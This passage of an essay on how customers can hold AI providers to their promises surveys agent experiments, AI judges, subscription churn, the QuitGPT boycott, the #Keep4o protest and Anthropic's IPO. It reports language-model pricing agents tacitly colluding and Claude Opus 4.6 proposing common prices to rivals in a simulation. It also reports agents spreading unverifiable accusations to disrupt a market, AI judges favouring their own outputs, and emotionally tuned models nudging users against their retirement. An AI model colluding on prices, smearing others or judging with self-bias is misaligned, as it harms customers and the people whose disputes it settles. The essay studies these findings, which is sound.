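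Agents could play in a group without sanctions or join one whose members got 20 extra tokens to keep or spend on punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one. People in an earlier experiment of this kind handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward. All the models preferred rewards, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. This didn't always hurt cooperation. Agents running on Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the people did.

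OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed only 5.4 tokens on average, and its stated reasoning in one round was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that better reasoning may make models less cooperative. The later gossip experiments suggest instead that reasoning models follow incentives more closely, whether or not those incentives favour cooperation. That would make them more predictable enforcers, but they would need an incentive to act on Ana's case.

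Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of a recipient's units. Agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer than without the option. Claude agents punished in less than 0.1% of encounters and ended up richer than without it. The threat of punishment may have been enough to produce this gain, but it is hard to attribute the gain to an option the agents almost never used.

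More recent work is just as mixed. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish did not increase cooperation for models of any size tested, and some models punished whoever had contributed most. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a single run in which punishment worked well. Without punishment, contributions fell from 46% to zero. With it, they rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there, although the agents punished only at the beginning.

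*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared punishment with other ways of preventing cheating in a market. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. In any trade, an agent could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 agents programmed to cheat, in stages, and measured how well the honest agents did.

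| Rules of the market | Honest agents' total gains |
|---|---|
| A neutral mediator can carry out trades | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop partners and find new ones | 1,352 |
| A regulator warns, fines and suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| Agents can only talk | 1,209 |
| Agents can sign contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Everyone sees a reputation score | 1,105 |
| Victims can pay a fee to file a complaint | 852 |
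| Agents can pay to punish one another | 685 |

Ng and Shen think that letting agents spend points to punish one another came last because each agent left the punishing to the others, but that can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished, these agents should have done about as well as those that could only talk. Yet they did much worse even in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived. They may have wasted points punishing one another, or traded less to avoid being punished. Chance could also explain some of the ranking, since each set of rules ran only once.

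The complaints system failed because agents rarely filed, even when they stood to gain. Filing cost 1, a successful victim received 3, and a false complaint brought a further fine of 2. An adjudicator checked each complaint against a public record of trades, so a real victim could expect to come out 2 ahead. An advocate for Ana would need better judgement than these agents showed about which complaints are worth making.

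Mediation did best because it prevented cheating. Once both sides had handed a trade to the mediator, neither could keep the other's goods without paying. Mediation also did well in Tewolde and colleagues' games, where it raised the average payoff to 70%. Binding contracts did even better there, at 80%. But agents in Ng and Shen's market often refused to sign contracts or broke them, and trade fell by more than three quarters. Both tools resemble Krier's automated escrow, and Ana could use them only if her provider agreed.

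Ng and Shen also replaced the programmed cheats with language models that tried to wreck the market by talking. The most effective ones cited a real trade and added an accusation that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. In one 50-round stretch, trade between honest agents was 28.5% lower than with the programmed cheats. A provider could discredit Ana in the same way, by citing a real payment to her and hinting that she got it dishonestly.

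### When a stranger is the victim

In most of these games, every victim is a player whom the others may meet, so there are no bystanders. The game in *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Ana's situation. One player divides 30 points between itself and another. An observer with 10 points and no stake in the split can then give up a set number of them, between 0 and 9, to wipe out the divider's earnings. Four models punished more often than 1,017 human participants did, and were generally less deterred when punishing meant giving up many points.

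Ana would welcome enforcers like these, with some reservations. The models punished a 16–14 split about as readily as a 20–10 split, which gives a cheat little reason to take 16 points instead of 20. The two reasoning models were also more sensitive than the other two to what they had to give up to punish, so more calculating enforcers might do less for strangers. Models punished more when the researchers first asked them to report their emotions, which suggests that a different prompt could change the result.

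*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) found that 65% of agents punished selfish behaviour towards someone else when others could see them do it, but only 49% did so in private. In the human experiment this study was based on, people put more trust in those who had punished. If AIs judged one another in the same way, some might stand up for Ana to improve their own reputation.

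Neither study had a human victim from outside the group of trading agents, and there seems to be no published experiment that did. The condition that AIs treat a breach against a human as a warning to themselves is therefore apparently untested. The agents in Liu and colleagues' study also had invented personas and played a game that psychologists designed for people, so they may have been imitating human players. A proper test would let agents trade with one another for many rounds, then have one of them cheat a person who buys nothing from the rest. Researchers could then compare how much trade the cheat loses with how much it loses after an identical breach against an AI.

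### Cooperation at the customer's expense

Sellers who keep prices high together face much the same problem as traders who keep promises. Each could gain by undercutting the others, but a price war would follow. Let k be a seller's profit per period at the shared high price, u its profit in the one period when it undercuts, and n its profit in each period of normal competition after that. Keeping the price high pays if

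d ≥ (u − k)/(u − n)

If k is 12, u is 18 and n is 10, then the discount factor d must be at least 6/8, or 0.75. The same discount factor helps determine whether a provider keeps its word. Patient AIs would find it easier to keep promises to one another, but also to overcharge customers by punishing any seller that offered a lower price.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested a model of this kind with agents running on DeepSeek-R1. The agents repeatedly set prices for competing products and saw how much they sold and earned. The researchers made some of them patient by telling them to maximise profit over a longer period. Two patient agents settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level without being told to coordinate. In their written reasoning, they stressed avoiding price wars.

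| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a simpler algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
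| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers in patience, data and type of algorithm lowered prices, but a difference in ability hardly lowered them, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Three sellers reached higher prices than two, though more slowly, and the price came close to the competitive level only with five. That is worrying for a market with a few leading AI companies, although the experiment used simulated customers and mostly one family of models.

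Keppo and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms, which found that profit margins rose only where all the local competitors used them. In simulations, the problem appeared before language models. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that simple learning programs captured roughly 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, and also studies other programs that don't do this. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, showed that language models could also reach high prices by themselves.

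How a company sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which sellers offer identical products and the cheapest gets all the customers, so prices should fall almost to cost. Prices stayed high when two agents each set a new price every period after reading the full history of both sellers' prices, but fell towards the competitive level when the agents worked from summaries and chose a range of prices to draw from over the next 25 or 50 periods. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

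Agents that can talk to one another may openly agree on prices. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer, told only to maximise profit, used an optional chat channel to form cartels. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a February 2026 report by the testing company Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rivals in a simulated vending-machine business and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked".

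If rival providers' agents learned to match one another's poor terms as well as prices, Ana's best alternative would get worse and E would fall. Even if customers could switch easily, their threat to leave would carry less weight. More sellers with different goals and algorithms would protect customers from a cartel, but such varied sellers might find it harder to act together against a provider that broke its promises.

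### Could customers' agents break a cartel?

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, showed in a theoretical model that high prices can collapse if even a very small number of human sellers stop using AI agents and follow a simple learning strategy instead. But if the remaining AI agents can tell who has defected and adapt, prices can stay high however many sellers there are.

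It is much less clear whether customers' agents could do the same, and researchers don't appear to have tested this directly. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) analyses a market in which an AI shopping assistant can lead sellers on a platform to cut their prices, but those sellers were already competing. Affonso's *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which, without any agreement between them, a platform learned to arrange its rankings and sellers their product descriptions to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping assistants. The combined harm to customers was more than twice what it would have been if the two tactics had worked independently.

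Comparing more products might even raise prices. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn’t Always Drive Prices Higher* describes research in which sellers' algorithms learned to bid less for advertising, which cut their costs and lowered prices. According to PYMNTS's *AI Pricing Isn’t the Enemy Consumers Think It Is*, this happened when buyers compared few products, but prices rose above the usual level when buyers compared many. An AI assistant can compare far more products than a person would, so assistants could push prices up if the same pattern holds for AI shoppers.

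Advocates could perhaps weaken a cartel by making it more tempting to leave. In the earlier example, suppose the agents of 10,000 customers offered a large contract to the first seller that cut its price, and this raised u from 18 to 30. The cartel would then last only if d were at least 18/20, or 0.9. This extension of the formula is untested, and the other sellers might match the offer.

### AI judges

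Someone has to decide whether Ana's provider broke its promise before anyone punishes it. An AI could do this cheaply, but it might favour the provider's AI. Developers already use models to grade other models' answers, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises the research on how well this works. Early studies found high agreement between AI judges and people. They also found that the order of the answers could change the verdict, and that AI judges tended to prefer longer answers and answers they had written themselves.

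*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains that a model's preference for its own answers is hard to measure because those answers may really be better. In an invented example, model A prefers its own answers to model B's 70% of the time, while B, judging the same answers, prefers A's 55% of the time. The quality of the answers can't by itself explain the gap of 15 percentage points, which could arise because A overrates its own answers, B overrates its own, or both. Researchers can learn more from tasks with a checkable right answer, because they then know which answer should have won.

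Some studies that adjusted for quality still found that judges favoured their own outputs and those of other models from the same family. Another found that judges favoured models that worked similarly to them. A panel of judges from several developers would therefore be fairer than a single judge, though the advantage would be smaller if the developers' models had come to resemble one another.

Hiding who wrote each document would help, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels marking an answer as the judge's own or another model's can bias the verdict. But it might not be enough. Some researchers link the bias to how predictable a text is to the judge, and writing like a model's own may be predictable to it even without a name attached. For this reason alone, a judge from the provider's model family could favour the provider's defence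 in Ana's dispute. A fair procedure could at least limit the length of both sides' documents and have the judge read them in both orders.

Grading answers is also a much narrower task than settling a dispute. Ana's judge would have to interpret her agreement and work out what had happened to her account, so a good score at picking the better of two answers is weak evidence of how often it would get her case right. Even an accurate and impartial judge would need the account records, which her provider keeps.

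## Exit in practice: subscription data and boycotts

Customers can punish an AI company themselves by cancelling their subscriptions, without waiting for other AIs to do it. Payment card records and a large boycott of ChatGPT in 2026 give some idea of how readily people leave and how much the company cares. This evidence concerns today's companies, which still need paying customers.

### Who pays, and who leaves

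*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9% of them paid for AI from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic, and nearly all the paying customers had plans costing $30 a month or less. PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026) puts the share who pay for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude higher, at 4.5%.

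According to Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, between 20% and 45% of subscribers were still paying for an AI service after a year, depending on the provider. Netflix and Spotify kept about 70% in the same data.

The records gave the date and amount of each payment and an anonymous code for each customer, so Egan and colleagues could follow one person's payments across providers. But a subscriber who switches cards can look like one who has cancelled. To make it more likely that they were seeing a person's main card, the researchers used only months with at least 20 transactions, which left 82 million people (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*).

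Switching rose around the release of major new models. Egan and colleagues take this as a sign that the services differ little and that moving between them is easy. When two services are nearly equal, a modest improvement in one can change which is better. Egan and colleagues also estimate that people who like one company's AI tend to like its rivals' too, and have only weak preferences for a particular company. Paying for several services at once is still common but has declined as each can now do more of what the others do.

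Most paying customers seem to have a credible exit, and it protects them well against some kinds of bad treatment. Faisal reports the researchers' estimate that a 10% price rise would cut demand by 46%, which would leave a company with about 59% of its previous revenue (1.1 × 0.54).

But every customer sees a price rise on their bill. Customers have no reason to leave over a broken promise that they never hear about, or that affects only a few other accounts, like the cut in Ana's payment. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users and found that nearly all of them worried about privacy, but that whether they acted depended more on what they knew than on how much they worried.

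The card data leave out businesses and people who use AI for free, and may miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores. They also can't show why somebody stopped paying, or whether that person moved to a rival's free service, went back to the free version of the same product or gave up on AI. The low retention rates therefore overstate how many people left their provider.

Established customers also seem to leave less readily than new ones. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow 40,857 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% were still subscribers. Faisal's card data puts six-month retention for OpenAI's customers at only 55%, but those were first-time subscribers, many of whom were presumably trying it out. YipitData may also have missed some cancellations,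 which would make the 80.4% figure too high.

Some people keep a subscription only because they haven't got round to cancelling it. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) found that subscribers were much more likely to cancel in months when their card was replaced and they had to renew actively. They estimate that inattention and the effort of cancelling roughly double sellers' revenue. Their study wasn't about AI, but it suggests that a boycott could cost a company money just by reminding subscribers what they are paying for.

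### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

The QuitGPT campaign began early in 2026, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes the organisers as a loose coalition of activists. According to a saved copy of its website from February, the campaign promised to stop promoting the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to ending all donations to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political fund. It also objected to advertisements in ChatGPT, environmental damage from data centres and OpenAI's departure from its charitable mission.

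OpenAI hadn't broken a contract with its paying customers, and their service was no worse than before. The boycott therefore tests whether customers can change a company's conduct by leaving, which isn't quite the same as enforcing a right like Ana's.

The campaign grew quickly after Friday 27 February, when Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it wouldn't loosen its limits on military use of Claude. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon agreement within hours. By Saturday, Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in American app downloads, as Axios reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

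#### How many people left?

The organisers' large totals don't measure cancellations. In February, TechRadar reported more than 17,000 signed pledges from people who had cancelled or said they would. Futurism reported more than 700,000 supporters that month, though people could take part just by spreading the word. According to a footnote on the saved web page, those who had "taken action" had shared the campaign on social media or joined on the site.

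Later totals also combined different kinds of action. On 2 March, *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported a claimed total of more than 1.5 million people, including those who had shared messages about the boycott. The claimed total soon reached 2.5 million, which FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* compared with ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. By June it was four million, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

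Some reports treated these totals as cancellations. *Raving Against the Machine*, an article based on interviews with the organisers, reports that the campaign got over four million people to cancel their subscriptions. In June, Everything-PR News' *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) still gave the older figure, describing it as 700,000 pledges to cancel. Faisal estimated that about six million Americans were paying for any of the four providers in April, which implies around five million for OpenAI. The campaign is international, so its supporters needn't be among those five million, but four million cancellations of paid subscriptions would be hard to reconcile with YipitData's finding that four in five American subscribers stayed.

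OpenAI has published no cancellation figures, so the best independent evidence comes from firms that track apps. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) cites data from the firm Sensor Tower showing that US uninstalls rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the previous day. One-star reviews rose by 775%.

A large percentage increase can still involve few people if the starting number is small. If one user in 10,000 deletes the app on a normal day, a 295% rise brings that to about four in 10,000. Lee also reports that the number of Americans using ChatGPT each day was only 2% lower than a week earlier.

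ChatGPT uninstalls stayed high through the spring. According to Sensor Tower figures reported by the website Techyes, they were 413% above the previous year's level in March and 132% above it in April. But ChatGPT's monthly users had grown by 78% over the year to April, and a larger user base produces more uninstalls even if nobody is angry. Uninstalls per user were therefore only about 30% higher in April than a year before (2.32/1.78).

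ChatGPT's growth slowed and its rivals gained, but Fortune (2026) had reported three weeks before the Pentagon deal that ChatGPT was losing consumers to Google's Gemini. Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, rising fastest from late January through February, according to card data in EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*. Most of those weeks came before OpenAI signed the deal, and Anthropic had also launched new products and a popular advertising campaign. The boycott probably led some customers to switch, but nobody has separated them from those who switched to get the newest model.

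#### What OpenAI changed

The campaign won no concessions on political donations, its original demand. Everything-PR News quotes OpenAI's reply that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI". Brockman defended his donations as consistent with the company's mission.

OpenAI made some concessions on the Pentagon contract. On 2 March it announced new wording to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) added that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

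Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes the change to a widespread backlash, which went far beyond cancelled subscriptions. It also notes that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new language. OpenAI's published terms allow the Pentagon to use its AI for "all lawful purposes", and critics disagreed about whether the additions closed the loopholes.

OpenAI also seems to have conceded little. It kept the contract and clarified a commitment on domestic surveillance that, by its account, the Pentagon already shared. In the exit-and-voice game, even a small threat can get a provider to return a benefit it hardly minds giving up. Ending the contract would have been a much better test of customers' leverage.

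### What a departure costs the company

Suppose a contract earns an AI company 50 million dollars a year (an invented figure) and customers want the company to drop it. A subscriber who pays 20 dollars a month brings in 240 dollars a year, so about 210,000 cancellations would offset the contract's revenue. But at the retention rates Faisal gives for OpenAI, a new subscriber pays for only about seven months of the first year on average, or about 140 dollars. Around 350,000 such subscribers would have to cancel to offset the same revenue.

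Easy switching therefore raises E, because people can leave whenever they like, but it can lower L, because the company expected to lose many of them anyway.

Cancelled subscriptions may cost a provider more than the lost fees if they frighten investors. The historian Rutger Bregman makes this argument in a passage quoted in the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, saying that investors are watching OpenAI's subscriber numbers closely. A company preparing to go public has good reason to avoid a visible fall in subscribers. This leverage is strongest around a share sale, so customers can't count on having it every year.

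The effect of a boycott also depends on which company people are leaving. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions provided about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, down from 75% in 2024, but only about 20% of Anthropic's. The same boycott would do much less damage to Anthropic unless businesses joined it. If the consumer share of OpenAI's revenue keeps falling, consumers will lose leverage over the company even if just as many are willing to leave.

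Free users have less to withhold than subscribers. Answering their questions costs money, so a company might even save money when they leave. But Bregman argues in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* that their conversations help improve the product. Egan and colleagues give this some support, since AI companies generally don't train on business customers' data. Advertising would give free users more leverage by making them more valuable, although QuitGPT objects to advertising.

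#### Swapping customers

Hirschman warned that equally bad suppliers can swap unhappy customers. In a growing market, a company may not need its competitors' customers, because until growth slows, new users can replace the people who leave in protest. Research described by the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026) found that AI assistants were expanding the market rather than competing for a fixed number of users, with the caveat that this might not last.

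High turnover also makes protest cancellations hard to detect. If a company normally loses 100,000 subscribers a month and then loses 105,000, it can't tell from the total whether the extra 5,000 left in anger or because a rival had released a better model. QuitGPT gave people a public way to explain why they were leaving, so some of its effect may have come from voice, including that of people who never had a paid subscription to cancel.

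However, the receipts suggest a net shift from ChatGPT to Claude. YipitData also followed 2,439 people who were paying for both at the end of 2025. Six months later, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% had kept only ChatGPT. These people aren't typical, because they had chosen to pay for Claude before the Pentagon dispute.

A small loss for a large company can also be a big gain for a small one. Lee estimates that ChatGPT had 60 times as many mobile users as Claude at the time of the dispute. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. So a boycott might do more to reward a company for refusing a contract than to punish another for accepting it. This could still influence AI companies, because each can see that keeping a popular promise brings in customers.

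Bregman thinks boycotts succeed when they are narrow and people have good alternatives, and cites the 2023 boycott of Bud Light beer. But an alternative has to be better on the point in dispute. QuitGPT directed people to Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. Claude was a sensible choice for someone worried about domestic surveillance, because Anthropic had refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A customer who objected to all military work would have gained little by switching to it, because Anthropic had been working for the Pentagon until that week and, as a commenter on the forum post pointed out, had agreed in December to let the government use its AI for missile and cyber defence.

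### Leaving AI altogether

When every provider does the thing people object to, people can protest only by giving up the product. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for this in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (September 2026), arguing that the leading AI companies are all doing something dangerous without the public's consent. A boycott of the whole industry would avoid Hirschman's problem, because no company would gain the customers that another lost, but participants would have to give up much more than in a boycott of one company.

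Some people would find it much harder than others to give up AI chatbots. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked Americans how much money they would need to go without them for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50 and the median was $11.40. Half would therefore stop for about half the price of a typical subscription or less, while a minority would need far more. Both figures had risen since July 2025, when the average was $98 and the median $3.40, so leaving is becoming harder.

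The question was about chatbots that people open on purpose. AI also runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones, as KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out, and nobody can cancel the AI in them separately. At work, the employer often chooses which AI people use. According to Webster's *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose* (2026), 86 million Americans use AI at work.

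People may still use a provider's AI after leaving the provider. The forum post about Bregman's argument discloses that the writer's own health organisation uses OpenAI's model in a tool that helps with clinical decisions. The organisation's patients could all delete ChatGPT and still get care that depends on OpenAI. They might be able to complain to the organisation, which is OpenAI's customer, but they have no subscription of their own to cancel.

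Providers can also make it harder to leave. Google has begun connecting Gemini to people's Gmail, photos, YouTube history and searches, and Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, suggests that this integration may be the key to keeping customers. An equally capable rival chatbot can be less useful if it lacks access to the same data. Anthropic, by contrast, has made it easier to switch to Claude by letting new customers import what another assistant remembers about them.

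Ana is at the far end of this range. She could get a different chatbot in a few minutes, but she would still depend on her provider for dealing with the town office and the clinic. The card data can make exit look easy because they cover people who were buying a convenience. A better test would follow people whose benefits or medical care depended on one company, but there don't seem to be any retention figures for them.

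### Running a model at home

People can stop using AI companies' services and still use AI by running an open-weight model on their own computers. The company that made the model then can't raise the price, read their conversations or replace the model with a worse one, so they don't need anyone to enforce promises about those things.

The supply of open models is growing. Amazon, which had mostly rented out computers for other companies' models, released a high-performing open model of its own in December 2026, as reported in PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* (2026). The best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones. That gap matters little to someone writing a letter to their landlord, but it could matter a lot to someone asking about an unusual symptom.

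The best open models are also too big for most home computers. The memory a model needs depends on its number of parameters, the values it learned in training. When compressed to four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can handle. A model with a trillion takes up 500 gigabytes and needs far more expensive equipment. So people who run AI at home usually use models that trail the best commercial ones by more than the best open models do.

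Suppose a suitable computer costs 2,400 dollars. Cancelling a 20-dollar monthly subscription would take ten years to cover that, not counting electricity, and the machine would be out of date long before then. Running a model at home makes sense mainly for people who already own the hardware or who care a lot about privacy and control.

If 200 households bought a 50,000-dollar server together, each would pay 250 dollars, though someone would have to maintain it. People can also rent computing power from a company that runs open models. Several companies can offer the same model, so a dissatisfied customer can switch suppliers and keep the assistant she is used to. She would again have to trust a company, which could see her data unless it used strong protections, but that company would be much easier to replace.

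An open model would help Ana but wouldn't solve her main problem. It could draft her complaint and tax return, and perhaps give her a second opinion on the medical advice. E would rise because she would have a better alternative to the provider's service. But the model couldn't pay her the missing 300 dollars a month or submit her forms to the town office. L would stay the same, so the provider would have no more reason than before to restore the money.

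## Voice in practice: protests, public statements and elections

People can also try to change what an AI company does without leaving it. ChatGPT's users tried this in 2025, as did scientists, protesters and voters in November 2026. These cases again concern today's companies.

### Bringing back GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI gave way within 24 hours after a flood of requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. But it brought the model back only for subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

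OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to the new model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. In the exit-and-voice game, these customers were in a strong position. No rival could offer them GPT-4o, but OpenAI had removed a reason to stay by withdrawing it, so a threat to cancel was believable. OpenAI could also meet their demand just by continuing to run a model it already had.

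*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that people opposed the loss of GPT-4o mainly because they had built it into their work or become attached to it as a companion. Losing the choice of model helped turn these private grievances into a protest about fair treatment. This partly supports Schoppa's view that people organise when they cannot leave, although these users could still leave ChatGPT.

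*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,400 posts from the movement by theme. About 8,800 dealt with OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, about 8,500 described people's experiences with GPT-4o, and about 6,300 were about the campaign itself. A few prolific writers could have a large effect on these counts. The counts still suggest that OpenAI couldn't have ended the dispute just by making GPT-5 warmer.

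The protesters may also have misjudged what they were losing. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that newer models were colder and, as its title indicates, concluded that empathy was not what had changed. It also mentions a researcher's worry that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

#### Plenty of notice

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Altman hadn't defined "plenty", so users could complain that 15 days was too short but couldn't prove that he had broken his promise.

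OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because it had used the protesters' feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and give people more control over it, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure may understate how many people minded, because OpenAI seems to have counted all users when only subscribers could choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

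This time OpenAI didn't back down. One explanation, based on the game, is that some of the cost of keeping an old model, such as maintenance and safety testing, stays the same however few people use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withdrawing GPT-4o saves $1 million a month and each subscriber who would leave over it is worth $10 a month. If 500,000 would leave, OpenAI saves $2 for each of them, so L is 5 and it keeps the model. If only 50,000 would leave, it saves $20 for each, so L is 0.5 and it withdraws the model. The remaining users may care as much as ever, but they lose their leverage when others move on.

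Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions before the deadline. They could do this partly because OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to software developers. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o. The protest had won subscribers six more months with GPT-4o and some influence over its successors, but no say in how long OpenAI would keep any of these models.

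### A warning before a share sale

Bregman's point about investors implies that a company is most vulnerable to its critics around a share sale. If so, Anthropic's critics had an ideal opportunity in November 2026, when the company was about to hold its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it.

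One of those accusations concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic states when it will slow down or add safeguards. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center objected that Anthropic had changed the policy in February, dropping commitments to pause development regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic could rewrite the policy because nobody outside the company could hold it to the earlier version.

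The statement had about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*) and more than 1,000 by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI developed as fast as possible. Bregman and Marcus, who had both called for boycotts, signed too. This range makes the statement hard to dismiss as one faction's view, but people who agreed on little else would have struggled to agree on a remedy. They asked the public to "reject" Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but didn't name anything the company could do to satisfy them.

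On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters made a clearer demand, calling for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety. In New York, police arrested at least four people who tried to block the entrance to the Nasdaq stock exchange's Times Square building. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* that protesters there had different grievances, including the risk to workers' pensions if AI shares collapsed and the military's use of Claude, so no single concession would have satisfied both groups.

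Karthik Tadepalli, who attended the San Francisco protest, thought it was much too friendly. In *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026), he describes signs that assumed the company meant well, including "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". One speaker called out "shut it down!" and then clarified that this meant only research on self-improving AI. Tadepalli thinks appealing to a company's conscience makes the danger look less urgent to outsiders. That may be true, but reminding a company of its promise could still affect employees who joined because of it.

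#### What the investors did

Politicians had already tried to intervene. New York City's elected Comptroller, Mark Levine, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to postpone its initial public offering until it had dealt with concerns about its governance, safety and pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. The Chinese financial news site Eastmoney (2026) reported that officials from five Democratic-led states had asked how the company reconciled its warnings of catastrophe with going public.

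On 27 October, Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Anthropic questions about its safety controls and finances and asked for answers by 3 November. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site DoNews, found no public sign that Warren's letter had delayed the listing.

Anthropic went ahead with its IPO on 19 November and raised more than 81 billion dollars, a record for any company. The offering valued it at 1.5 trillion dollars, and its market value rose to about 1.76 trillion by the end of the first day. Nine days later it had fallen towards 1 trillion. The statement probably didn't cause the fall, because the shares rose the day after it was published. Anthropic had already raised its money, so the immediate loss fell on shareholders.

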